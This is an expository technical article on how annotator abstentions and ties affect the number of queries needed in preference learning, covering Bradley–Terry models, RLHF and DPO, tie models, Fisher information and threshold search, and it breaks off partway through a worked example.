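# Query complexity of preference learning when annotators may abstain

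## Preference queries, decision boundaries and ways of declining to answer

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers people's preferences from their choices. A learning algorithm (the learner) sends queries to an annotator, who may be a person or another model. A query might ask which of two robot movements or two chatbot replies is better. The learner uses the answers to estimate a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for options the annotator values more.

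Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than the alternatives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one.

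Some pairs are hard to judge. In the usual format, forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two options however close they are. Other formats allow an abstention, written ⊥, which is any response that does not pick a side. Whether abstention saves queries depends heavily on how much information a forced answer to a close comparison gives. If the annotator still leans slightly towards the better option, the answer is a weak signal, and enough repetitions will reveal the preference. But repetition adds nothing if the annotator has no leaning, because the answer is then random.

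### The Bradley–Terry model and what it trains

The standard model of pairwise choice assumes a lean. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function σ of the utility gap, the difference in value between the two options:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

When two options differ in utility by 3, the annotator picks the better one 95% of the time. This falls to about 73% at a gap of 1 and 52.5% at a gap of 0.1. At a gap of zero, the annotator is equally likely to pick either option. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change them.

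Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One way to derive it is to require that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve, and the two models usually fit data about equally well. Both curves slope smoothly through the point where the difference in scores is zero, so both models assume a weak signal when two items are nearly equal. Neither model allows ties, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists extensions of Bradley–Terry that do.

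The best-known use of the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models towards replies that people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples. Next they have it write pairs of replies, ask annotators which reply in each pair is better, and train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

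$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which is Bradley–Terry with scores in place of utilities. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the "policy") to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for drifting far from where it started.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. For the best policy π under that penalised objective, the reward of a reply equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the tuned and starting models give the reply. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this approach with simpler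 implementation and more stable training.

Real annotators need not follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make errors when one option is far better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimizing the training loss still selects the version of it closest to their true choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. A trained reward model can therefore show a preference that varies smoothly across close pairs where the annotators had no such preference.

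### A comparison is a classification problem

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes each robot trajectory by a list of numerical features φ and takes its reward to be a weighted sum, w·φ. An annotator with weights w prefers A to B exactly when w·ψ is positive, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). A learner that predicts answers is therefore a two-class classifier with ψ as its input.

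Each possible query is then a point ψ in space, and the weights divide that space with a flat surface through the origin. On one side lie the pairs where the annotator prefers A, on the other the pairs where the annotator prefers B. The surface itself, where w·ψ = 0, holds the pairs that the annotator values equally. This is the decision boundary. (Doubling all the weights leaves it where it was, so error-free answers can fix the direction of w but never its length.)

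The simplest case has a single unknown. Suppose a longer answer has an added benefit x over a short one, and the extra reading reduces its utility to the annotator by θ*, where x and θ* are both between 0 and 1. The utility gap is x − θ*. The annotator prefers the longer answer when x is above θ* and the short one when x is below θ*, so the decision boundary is the point x = θ*. The learner does not know θ*, but it chooses x by choosing which pair of answers to show. In the notation of Bıyık and Sadigh, the features are benefit and length, ψ is (x, 1) and the weights are (1, −θ*).

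Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse this threshold problem in general terms for an annotator who can give either of the two answers or abstain (⊥). The abstention rate is the probability of ⊥, and the flip rate is the probability that an answer, if given, names the wrong side. Both may vary with x. The flip rate stays below one half everywhere except at θ* if forced answers are weak signals, but equals one half across an interval around θ* if close comparisons are coin flips.

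Query complexity is the number of queries a learner needs to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Abstentions count towards the total.

### Binary search and its weak point

If the annotator always answers and never errs, the learner can find θ* by binary search. The learner first asks about x = 0.5. If the annotator prefers the longer answer, θ* lies below 0.5 and the next query is x = 0.25; otherwise θ* lies above 0.5 and the next query is x = 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can contain θ*, so after n queries the interval has length 2⁻ⁿ and its midpoint is within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of θ*. Six queries bring the error under 0.01, and nine bring it under 0.001. Bringing it under ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries.

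A learner that cannot choose x needs many more queries. If x is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the only useful answers are the two closest to θ*, one on either side. To have a 95% chance of an error below 0.01, the learner needs about 150 random queries, and for 0.001 about 1,500. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, uses this contrast between order log(1/ε) chosen queries and order 1/ε random ones to introduce active learning, in which the learner sees many unlabelled examples but only the labels it requests count towards its total. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the same comparison in terms of m, with log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels able to replace m random ones.

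With two possible answers, no strategy can do much better. Each comparison yields at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) states, and locating θ* to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) gives a lower bound of the same order, log(1/ε), for most nontrivial classes of classifiers.

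Active learning often keeps this saving in higher dimensions, and linear rewards are a favourable case because the boundary passes through the origin. Dasgupta reports that when examples are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, learning such a boundary takes on the order of d·log(d/ε) labels with active learning and d/ε with random labelling. But he also gives cases where choosing queries barely helps. Suppose an annotator likes extra length only within a narrow range. Until the learner happens on a query inside that range, every answer is the same, so the learner cannot bisect. Finding a range of width ε takes about 1/ε queries, however the learner chooses them.

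Annotator errors do more damage. Suppose θ* is 0.45 and the annotator answers the first query, at x = 0.5, wrongly. The search moves to the interval from 0.5 to 1 and stays there. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate approaches 0.5, so the error approaches 0.05 however many queries follow. Many methods for learning linear rewards have the same weakness because they treat each answer as a cut that removes part of the space of possible weights. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found such methods highly vulnerable to false answers.

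The obvious remedy is to repeat the query, but this takes many repetitions close to θ*, where the search needs them. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because the most informative examples typically also have the least reliable labels. If the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry curve, scaled so that answers at distance 0.3 from θ* are right 95% of the time, answers at distance 0.01 are right 52.5% of the time. A majority vote at that distance needs about 1,100 independent answers to reach 95% reliability, whereas the entire error-free search took six. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that answers so close to θ* are still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If they are coin flips, repeating the query does not improve reliability.

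Binary search also assumes that the learner can ask about any x. Balcan and colleagues point out that hired annotators have trouble labelling artificial examples, and there may be no pair of natural-looking answers whose benefits differ by exactly 0.45. Yan and colleagues still let the learner ask about any x, which separates the effect of the annotator's errors and abstentions from that of a limited supply of examples.

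### What an abstention can mean

An annotator who may abstain can use abstention to mark a close pair instead of guessing. But people also abstain for reasons unrelated to closeness, and the learner receives the same ⊥ each time unless the interface separates the reasons.

An annotator who declares a tie abstains from choosing but reports that the two options are about equally good. If the annotator judges accurately, a tie at x = 0.4 means that the boundary θ* is near 0.4.

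Christiano and colleagues asked annotators to press "tie" when two clips looked about the same and a separate key, "can't tell", when they could not follow or evaluate what was happening. For a task in which a simulated robot balances a pendulum, they told annotators to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen, since one attempt might have been far better than the other without the annotator seeing it. They therefore recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" pairs. Discarding these pairs protects the reward model from bad data, but the query still uses the annotator's time.

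An annotator can also understand both options fully without judging either one better or the two equal. Philosophers call such options incomparable or, in Ruth Chang's account, "on a par", which Chang treats as a further way two options can compare. Chang's test is the small-improvement argument, as Rabinowicz sets it out. Suppose an annotator cannot choose between a blunt, accurate reply and a gentler, vaguer one, and the blunt reply is then improved slightly. If the original two were exactly equal, the annotator should now prefer the improved reply, so if the annotator still has no preference, they were not equal.

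Real annotators overlook small differences, which complicates the test. If an annotator misses utility gaps up to size b, the improvement must exceed 2b before a continued lack of preference rules out a tie. Incomparability can also make it impossible to represent preferences with utility numbers. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, an annotator has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and a third topping, but prefers the third topping to mushroom. If "no preference" means equal utility, all three toppings must have the same utility, which contradicts that last preference.

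An annotator refuses when they are unwilling to answer, even if they have a clear preference. They may withhold it because the replies describe self-harm, for example, or because the question touches on religion, so the utility gap between the replies can be of any size.

An annotator who could form an opinion may still abstain to avoid the effort, which survey researchers call satisficing. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared two explanations of what a "no opinion" option does. In the first, it spares people without an opinion from having to invent one. In the second, it discourages people who do have opinions from making the effort to report them. Their evidence favoured the second, which became the conventional wisdom and which *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reassesses. Christiano and colleagues seem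 to have had a similar worry, since they told their Atari annotators to avoid "can't tell" unless truly confused.

What an abstention means also depends on the other answers available. *Scale sensitive response behavior* relays a list of reasons for choosing "don't know" other than lack of knowledge, and two of them arise only when the form has no middle or neutral option. Feedback interfaces for language models differ in whether they offer one. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, whose graded answers developers then reduced to a binary signal for training. If the eight-point scale had an "unsure" button, annotators would probably use it for ties as well as for other kinds of abstention.

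### When the classifier abstains

Much of the literature on "active learning with abstention" concerns abstention by the trained classifier, not the annotator. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), the classifier may decline to decide hard cases, as when a medical imaging system passes a scan to a human expert. The scoring rule sets a fixed penalty for declining, so the learner need not use queries to settle every case near the boundary, and it can need exponentially fewer labels than random labelling. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) draws a natural correspondence between a classifier's ⊥ and a request for a label. An annotator's ⊥, by contrast, arrives after the learner has already used the query. Yan and colleagues allow only the annotator to abstain. Their learner must return a single threshold, which predicts a preference on either side. Some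 preference learners leave pairs undecided to help choose which comparisons to ask an annotator next.

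## What an abstention reveals that a forced choice hides

An annotator who would declare a tie but has to choose may name the option that seems slightly better, which gives a weak signal, or pick at random, which gives none. Models based on these two behaviors can predict exactly the same rate of ties but differ in how much information an answer gives when ties aren't allowed.

### Ties as small perceived gaps

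Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties suits the weak-signal account. As Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the model assumes that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to register small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the observed difference falls below a threshold.

Let d be the utility gap, positive when A is better. The annotator perceives d + ε, where ε is random noise with P(ε < t) = σ(t). They answer A if the perceived gap is above b, B if it is below −b, and "tie" if it lies in between. The range from −b to b is the indifference band, and b is its half-width. An answer of A requires ε > b − d, which has probability σ(d − b). The same argument with the signs reversed gives B, and ties take up the rest:

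$$P(A)=\sigma(d-b),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-b),\qquad P(\text{tie})=\sigma(d+b)-\sigma(d-b)$$

Setting b to zero removes the ties and leaves the Bradley–Terry model, which the weak-signal account also predicts when the annotator has to choose. Suppose d is 1 and b is ln 2, about 0.69. The annotator answers A 57.6% of the time, declares a tie 26.9% of the time and wrongly answers B 15.5% of the time. Allowing ties makes the remaining answers more reliable, since 21.2% of them are flipped, compared with 26.9% under forced choice.

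Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It starts from Luce's choice axiom, which in this setting fixes the odds of A against B at e^d, with or without a tie button. (The Rao–Kupper model violates this.) Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. Together these requirements give

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

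where ν sets how common ties are. Both models make ties most likely at a gap of zero, and their curves look similar. But at a gap of 1, Davidson's flip rate stays at 26.9% however many ties the annotator declares. The tie button reduces the number of answers without improving the ones that remain.

### How much one answer tells about the gap

Fisher information measures how much one response tells about an unknown quantity, here d. A response is informative if its probability changes quickly as d changes. Summing over the possible responses r,

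$$I(d)=\sum_r \frac{P_r'(d)^2}{P_r(d)}$$

where P′ is the rate of change of P. After n independent answers, a good estimate of d has a standard error of about 1/√(nI), so doubling the information halves the number of queries.

Under forced choice the formula reduces to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.250 at a gap of zero. With Rao–Kupper ties, A and B each have probability s = σ(−b) at that point, and their probabilities change at rates s(1 − s) and −s(1 − s). The probability of a tie is at its peak, so its rate of change is zero. The information is therefore

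$$I(0)=2s(1-s)^2$$

For a gap near zero, the Fisher information per answer is largest at s = 1/3, where it equals 8/27, or 0.296. This corresponds to b = ln 2 and an annotator who declares ties on a third of exactly equal pairs. The information drops below the forced-choice figure of 0.25 once b exceeds about 1.44, and at b = 2 it is 0.185. Estimating such a gap to a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 forced answers. When the annotator may declare ties, it takes about 340 answers at b = ln 2 and about 540 at b = 2.

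The picture changes away from zero. These are the values for the weak-signal account, assuming that the learner knows b:

| Gap d | Forced choice | Ties allowed, b = ln 2 | Ties allowed, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.254 |

An annotator with a wide band gives little information about pairs of equally good items, because they call about three-quarters of those pairs ties. The same annotator is very informative at a gap of 2, the edge of the band, where a small change in the gap often changes the answer from a tie to A. Under forced choice, the learner would get much less information from that pair, because the annotator would nearly always answer A.

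Each format hides something the other shows, so neither is better at every gap. The learner never sees the annotator's perceived gap directly. A forced answer shows only its sign, so a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. A tie shows that the perceived gap was small but not its sign. If the annotator could report the perceived gap exactly, each answer would carry information of 1/3, whatever the true gap. When the true gap is zero, forced choice captures 75% of that information, and allowing ties with the best threshold captures 89%.

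A four-point scale (clearly A, slightly A, slightly B, clearly B) shows both the sign and the rough size of the gap. If the boundary between "clearly" and "slightly" lies at b = 2, the information at a gap of zero is 0.295, compared with 0.185 with a single tie button. This gain depends entirely on the weak-signal account, because it requires annotators to choose "slightly" when the gap seems small to them.

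Not knowing b only slightly reduces the learner's information about d. At a gap of zero, the learner loses nothing when it has many answers, because an error in b does not bias the estimate of d. At a gap of 1, with b = ln 2 and a single pair to learn from, the information falls from 0.262 to 0.231, which is still more than forced choice provides. A learner that pools many pairs from the same annotator loses less.

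The choice between Rao–Kupper and Davidson matters more. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good options tie half the time, which means b = ln 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. At a gap of zero, a query then gives information of 0.281 under Rao–Kupper and 0.125 under Davidson. If Davidson's model is right, half of these queries end in ties and the remaining answers are no more reliable than forced ones, so the tie button doubles the number of queries needed to measure a gap near zero. A developer could check this before adopting a tie button by measuring whether answers become more accurate when annotators may decline.

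### If the forced answer is a coin flip

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, combine Rao–Kupper ties with the coin-flip account. They assume that annotators who would declare a tie, but have to choose, pick each option with equal probability. The chance of a forced answer of A is then

$$P(A)+\tfrac12 P(\text{tie})=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d-b)+\sigma(d+b)\big]$$

On this account, allowing ties never loses information. A learner could replace each tie with a coin flip and get a dataset with exactly the same statistics as forced answers. It could therefore learn anything that it could learn from forced answers, and it would usually do better by keeping the ties.

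The size of the loss depends on how often annotators are undecided. At a gap of zero, the information per answer is:

| Half-width b | Equal pairs called ties | Ties allowed | Forced, weak signal | Forced, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 33% | 0.296 | 0.250 | 0.198 |
| ln 3 | 50% | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.185 | 0.250 | 0.044 |

If forced answers are coin flips, the tie button reduces the number of queries needed at this point by a fraction exactly equal to the tie rate. For the annotator with b = 2, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,270 queries with forced answers and 540 with ties allowed. On the weak-signal account, 400 forced answers would be enough. So for the same record of ties, the tie button could greatly reduce the number of queries or moderately increase it, depending on how the annotator would answer if forced to choose.

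The weak-signal and coin-flip accounts differ only on close pairs. For the same annotator at a gap of 2, the information in a forced answer is 0.105 under the weak-signal account and 0.093 under the coin-flip account.

Even with coin flips, forced answers in this model lean very slightly towards the better option, because perceptual noise sometimes pushes a small gap outside the band. If the noise is tiny compared with the band, the lean disappears for pairs well inside it.

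Coin flips also distort the gaps that a reward model learns. Liu and colleagues derive the gap that a Bradley–Terry fit would assign to a pair:

$$\hat d=d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}},\qquad \theta=e^b$$

The correction always has the opposite sign to d, so gaps shrink towards zero but keep their direction. A true gap of 1 appears as 0.90 when b = ln 2 and as 0.45 when b = 2. The shrinkage is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for b = ln 2 and 1.33 for b = 2.

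Liu and colleagues argue that ties are common, citing HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Other researchers had trained ten reward models on it. In one pair, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and both replies ask what the user has in mind. The models' average estimated gap between the replies is 0.003, which seems reasonable to call a tie. But the estimated gap would also be near zero if half the annotators strongly preferred one reply and half strongly preferred the other.

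### Three explanations of an even split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which explanations of annotator disagreement the data can rule out. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which may reflect values, habits of judging or a particular reading of the task. Annotators respond to each comparison with A (+1), B (−1) or neither (0), where "neither" covers ties, refusals and incomparability. Types may differ in how often they give each response.

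Three numbers describe a comparison. The mean preference μ is the average response, or the share preferring A minus the share preferring B. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance, across types, of each type's average response. It is high when different people reliably give different answers, and falls to zero when all types have the same average response, even if individual answers vary. The non-binary mass α is the probability of "neither", so it equals the abstention rate when annotators may abstain. Under forced choice, the model replaces each "neither" with a fair coin flip, so a forced answer is A with probability (1 + μ)/2, whatever the values of τ and α.

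An even split means that μ is zero. It can arise in very different ways:

| Explanation | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, unpredictably | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

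The paper's main theorem shows that anonymous forced answers determine μ but leave a range of possible values for the other two numbers. The non-binary mass α can be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|, and for a given α, persistent disagreement τ can be anything from 0 to 1 − μ² − α. For example, a split of 70% to 30% gives μ = 0.4. Undecided annotators act as fair coins and add equally to both sides, so if B received only 30% of the answers, at most 60% of annotators can have been undecided. Any smaller share is also possible. If nobody was undecided, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

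Two explanations with the same μ produce the same distribution of forced answers, so any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however many forced choices are collected. This matters if the explanations call for different responses. A developer might average over more annotators in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and collect a different kind of feedback in the third.

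Repeat questions and abstentions each supply one missing number. If the learner asks the same annotators twice, the covariance of their two answers equals τ, which is also twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. If annotators may abstain, the learner observes α directly, and μ as well. With repeat questions alone, the learner can identify a population with two firm camps but can't tell unpredictable annotators from undecided ones. Abstentions identify the undecided but leave firm camps and unpredictability indistinguishable, so the learner needs both methods to recover all three numbers.

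The result for repeats requires the two answers to be independent given the annotator's type, but real annotators may remember their first answer. Someone who answered at random the first time and then repeated the answer for consistency would look like someone with a firm preference, and the estimate of τ would be too high.

Saravanan and colleagues also show that a single abstain button reveals only the total of ties and incomparability, while separate buttons reveal the share of each. Asking the same annotator twice with an abstain button also shows whether a few people abstain habitually or everyone abstains occasionally, and whether frequent abstainers tend to favour a particular side.

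In this model, if undecided annotators flip fair coins when forced to choose, a forced answer has variance 1 − μ², and an answer with an abstain option has variance 1 − α − μ². At an even split, the abstain option therefore reduces the number of answers needed to estimate μ by a fraction α. This matches the saving in the coin-flip column above, but does not require assuming logistic noise or an indifference band.

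### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three responses to disagreement into a rule. If α exceeds a threshold, ask for richer feedback. If it does not but τ exceeds its own threshold, personalise. Otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. For Q comparisons, the rule chooses correctly every time with probability at least 1 − δ if each comparison has

$$n\ge\frac{C}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

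answers of each kind, where Γ is the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. The constant C is 2 for answers with an abstain option, 32 for repeat pairs and 128 for ordinary forced answers. Measuring abstention is cheap because the learner only has to count. Estimating τ means subtracting one noisy estimate from another.

These constants overstate the difference. The estimate of α has variance at most 1/(4n), and the average product of repeated answers, from which the learner computes τ, has variance at most 1/n. These bounds differ by a factor of four per observation, or eight per query, since each repeat pair uses two queries.

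The paper's simulation shows how loose the guarantee is. It has 360 comparisons, 120 for each of the three responses, with both thresholds at 0.15 and true values of 0.02 or 0.35. For 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,260 answers with an abstain option, 20,200 repeat pairs and 80,800 forced answers per comparison. The simulation used 512 forced answers and 2 to 64 of each of the other kinds. The combined data still recovered all three responses reliably, although the simulation measured average accuracy and not the chance of getting all 360 right. Both abstentions and repeats were needed, because the data missed the undecided cases without abstentions and the firm camps without repeats.

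Forced answers alone did no better than chance, and could not have done better, because all three groups of comparisons had the same values of μ. The forced-answer rule always treated disagreement as noise, which is correct a third of the time. The simulated annotators also obeyed every assumption of the model, including the fair coin, so the simulation is a good check on the algebra and sample sizes but provides no evidence about how people behave when they have to choose.

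### What the fitted scores recover

Most developers want scores for replies, not an explanation of each split among annotators. According to Pukdee and colleagues, developers can use comparison data to learn the probability that one reply beats the other for each prompt and pair of replies. Saravanan and colleagues' notation for this probability is (1 + μ)/2. Two populations with the same win probabilities therefore lead to the same reward model, even if one is divided into groups with firm, opposing preferences and the other has no preferences at all.

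A single set of scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected replies come from independent sources. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this condition can fail when someone writes the preferred reply by editing the rejected one. Coin flips can also prevent an exact match. Suppose three replies have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and annotators have a band of b = 2. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, forced answers make each gap of 1 look like 0.45 and the gap of 2 look like 1.05. No three scores can produce all of these gaps, because the two smaller ones add up to 0.90 rather than 1.05, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

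More data does not remove this kind of error. When Pukdee and colleagues trained models on 131,072 simulated comparisons, the average error in the predicted win probabilities was 0.028 if the comparisons followed Bradley–Terry and 0.066 if they did not.

They also show what makes scores easy to learn when Bradley–Terry does hold. A model orders two replies correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap, so a rough estimate is enough when the gap is large. Learning also depends on connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the training data constrain the score differences that matter at test time. In one simulation, they kept the order of the replies but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose, mainly on the closest pairs and mainly when data was scarce. In another, choosing comparisons for better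 connectivity did not help when the gaps were too small. Close pairs limited accuracy even though every simulated answer carried a weak signal.

Close win probabilities need not come from close utilities, however. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of annotator who compare summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
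|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average utility, but DPO ranks medium first. Its ranking follows the Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a summary to a random alternative. If each annotator type follows Bradley–Terry, medium beats long 50.3% of the time. This is a near tie even though nobody in the population values the two equally, and a third of annotators have a utility gap of 3 between them. Repeating questions would expose these preferences, because two different annotators would disagree half the time, but one annotator asked twice would change their answer only 29% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same problem more generally, noting that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones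 too little.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the average utility across types cannot be determined from anonymous comparisons. They can partly correct DPO if each comparison is linked to another from the same annotator, which is similar to asking repeat questions, as Saravanan and colleagues do. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also find that two-way comparisons are too limited to identify hidden types. They propose "ternary preferences", which are rankings of three replies, not two-way comparisons with a tie option.

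An abstain option would not replace either of these. Shirali and colleagues' examples and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) give each type or user a separate Bradley–Terry curve. Annotators modeled this way always pick a side, so α is zero and there are no abstentions to observe.

### Testing for a lean

Saravanan and colleagues also consider what happens without the assumption that undecided annotators flip a fair coin. If they instead pick A with probability λ, the average forced answer becomes μ + (2λ − 1)α. When λ is unknown, forced answers no longer determine even μ. For example, 70% of forced answers could favor A even if nobody prefers A, 30% of annotators prefer B, and the other 70% have no preference but always pick the option on the left, where A is shown.

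For this reason they describe the fair coin as the assumption most favourable to forced choice. That is true if the bias is unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the left-hand option. But on the weak-signal account, undecided annotators tend to pick the better option, so an abstain button hides the bias that the learner is meant to measure.

The accounts make different predictions about λ, so an experiment could distinguish them. Liu and colleagues describe a suitable procedure, although they use it only to define their model. The experimenter offers a tie button, then asks anyone who declares a tie to choose anyway. If these second answers match the better option half the time, they are coin flips. The options should appear in random order so that a habit of picking one side cancels out.

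The number of ties needed for the test depends heavily on the choice of pairs. For an annotator with b = ln 2, the weak-signal account predicts that second answers will favour the better option 57.7% of the time at a gap of 1, but only 50.8% of the time at a gap of 0.1. Reliably detecting the larger lean takes roughly 300 ties, while the smaller one takes nearly 30,000. The best test pairs are therefore those that annotators often call ties even though other evidence, such as many clear answers from similar annotators, shows that one option is better.

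## Finding a decision boundary from abstentions

If an annotator abstains more often as x gets closer to the boundary θ*, a learner that chooses its own queries can find θ* by moving towards the values of x where abstentions are most frequent. Yan and colleagues analysed how many queries this takes in a 2015 paper, *Active Learning from Noisy and Abstention Feedback*, and more generally in their 2016 paper. The learner can need far fewer queries than it would without using abstentions, but this depends on how the annotator behaves very close to the boundary, and standard models of ties don't meet the required condition.

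### Conditions on the annotator

Let Δ be the distance from x to θ*, and let f(Δ) describe how often the annotator answers at that distance. The analysis uses three conditions: monotonicity, rate limits and steepness.

Monotonicity is the weakest condition. It requires the annotator to abstain at least as often at x as at any point farther from θ*. The flip rate must never exceed one half, but it can equal one half everywhere, which would make every answer a coin flip.

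The rate limits cap both abstentions and errors:

$$P(\bot\mid x)\le 1-f(\Delta),\qquad \text{flip rate}\le \tfrac12\big(1-C\Delta^{\beta}\big)$$

Here f never decreases with distance, and C and β are constants. The exponent β describes how quickly answers become reliable as x moves away from θ*. With β = 0 and C = 1, the annotator never errs. With β = 1, the lean towards the better option grows in proportion to distance, as it does near the boundary in the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 2, it grows with the square of the distance, so answers to close comparisons are nearly random. If answers are completely random across an interval around θ*, no β fits unless C is zero, which makes the limit on errors trivial.

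Steepness is the strictest condition. The abstention rate must equal 1 − f(Δ), and for some positive constant c,

$$f\big(\tfrac23\Delta\big)\le(1-c)\,f(\Delta)\quad\text{for every }\Delta$$

Moving a third of the way towards the boundary must therefore always reduce the answer rate by at least a fraction c. If f(Δ) = Δ, the reduction is exactly a third. Since the learner could repeat this move indefinitely, the answer rate must fall to zero at θ*.

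Yan and colleagues give an example with θ* at 0.3 and an abstention rate of 1 − √Δ at distance Δ from θ*, which rises steeply near θ*. The annotator answers 10% of queries at a distance of 0.01 and 32% at 0.1. In a contrasting example, the abstention rate is 68% everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The learner can't locate θ* within that range by counting abstentions, so it has to rely on the answers.

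The steepness condition in the 2016 paper by Yan and colleagues is restrictive mainly because it requires the answer rate to fall all the way to zero. A reviewer called the condition very restrictive because it requires equality, but f can be any function, unknown to the learner, so the equality does little more than define f as the answer rate. The equality also implies that the annotator abstains equally often at equal distances on either side of θ*, but the proofs don't need this symmetry because they only compare points on the same side. They would still hold for an annotator who abstained more readily above θ* than below it, if the answer rate fell steeply on each side.

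### A search that counts answers

The 2016 algorithm is a conservative version of binary search. It maintains an interval that should contain θ*. It queries the interval's lower quarter point, midpoint and upper quarter point, and repeats these three queries until it has enough evidence to drop the bottom or top quarter.

Either of two results justifies dropping the top quarter. The first is that the annotator answers significantly more often at the upper quarter point than at the midpoint. If θ* were in the top quarter, the upper quarter point would be closer to it than the midpoint is, so the annotator would answer there no more often. The second is that answers at the upper quarter point significantly favour the longer reply, which means θ* lies below that point. The tests for the bottom quarter mirror these.

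Suppose that θ* is 0.45, the answer rate is f(Δ) = Δ and the flip rate is ½(1 − Δ). The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1:

| x | Distance from θ* | Expected answers in 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 30 |

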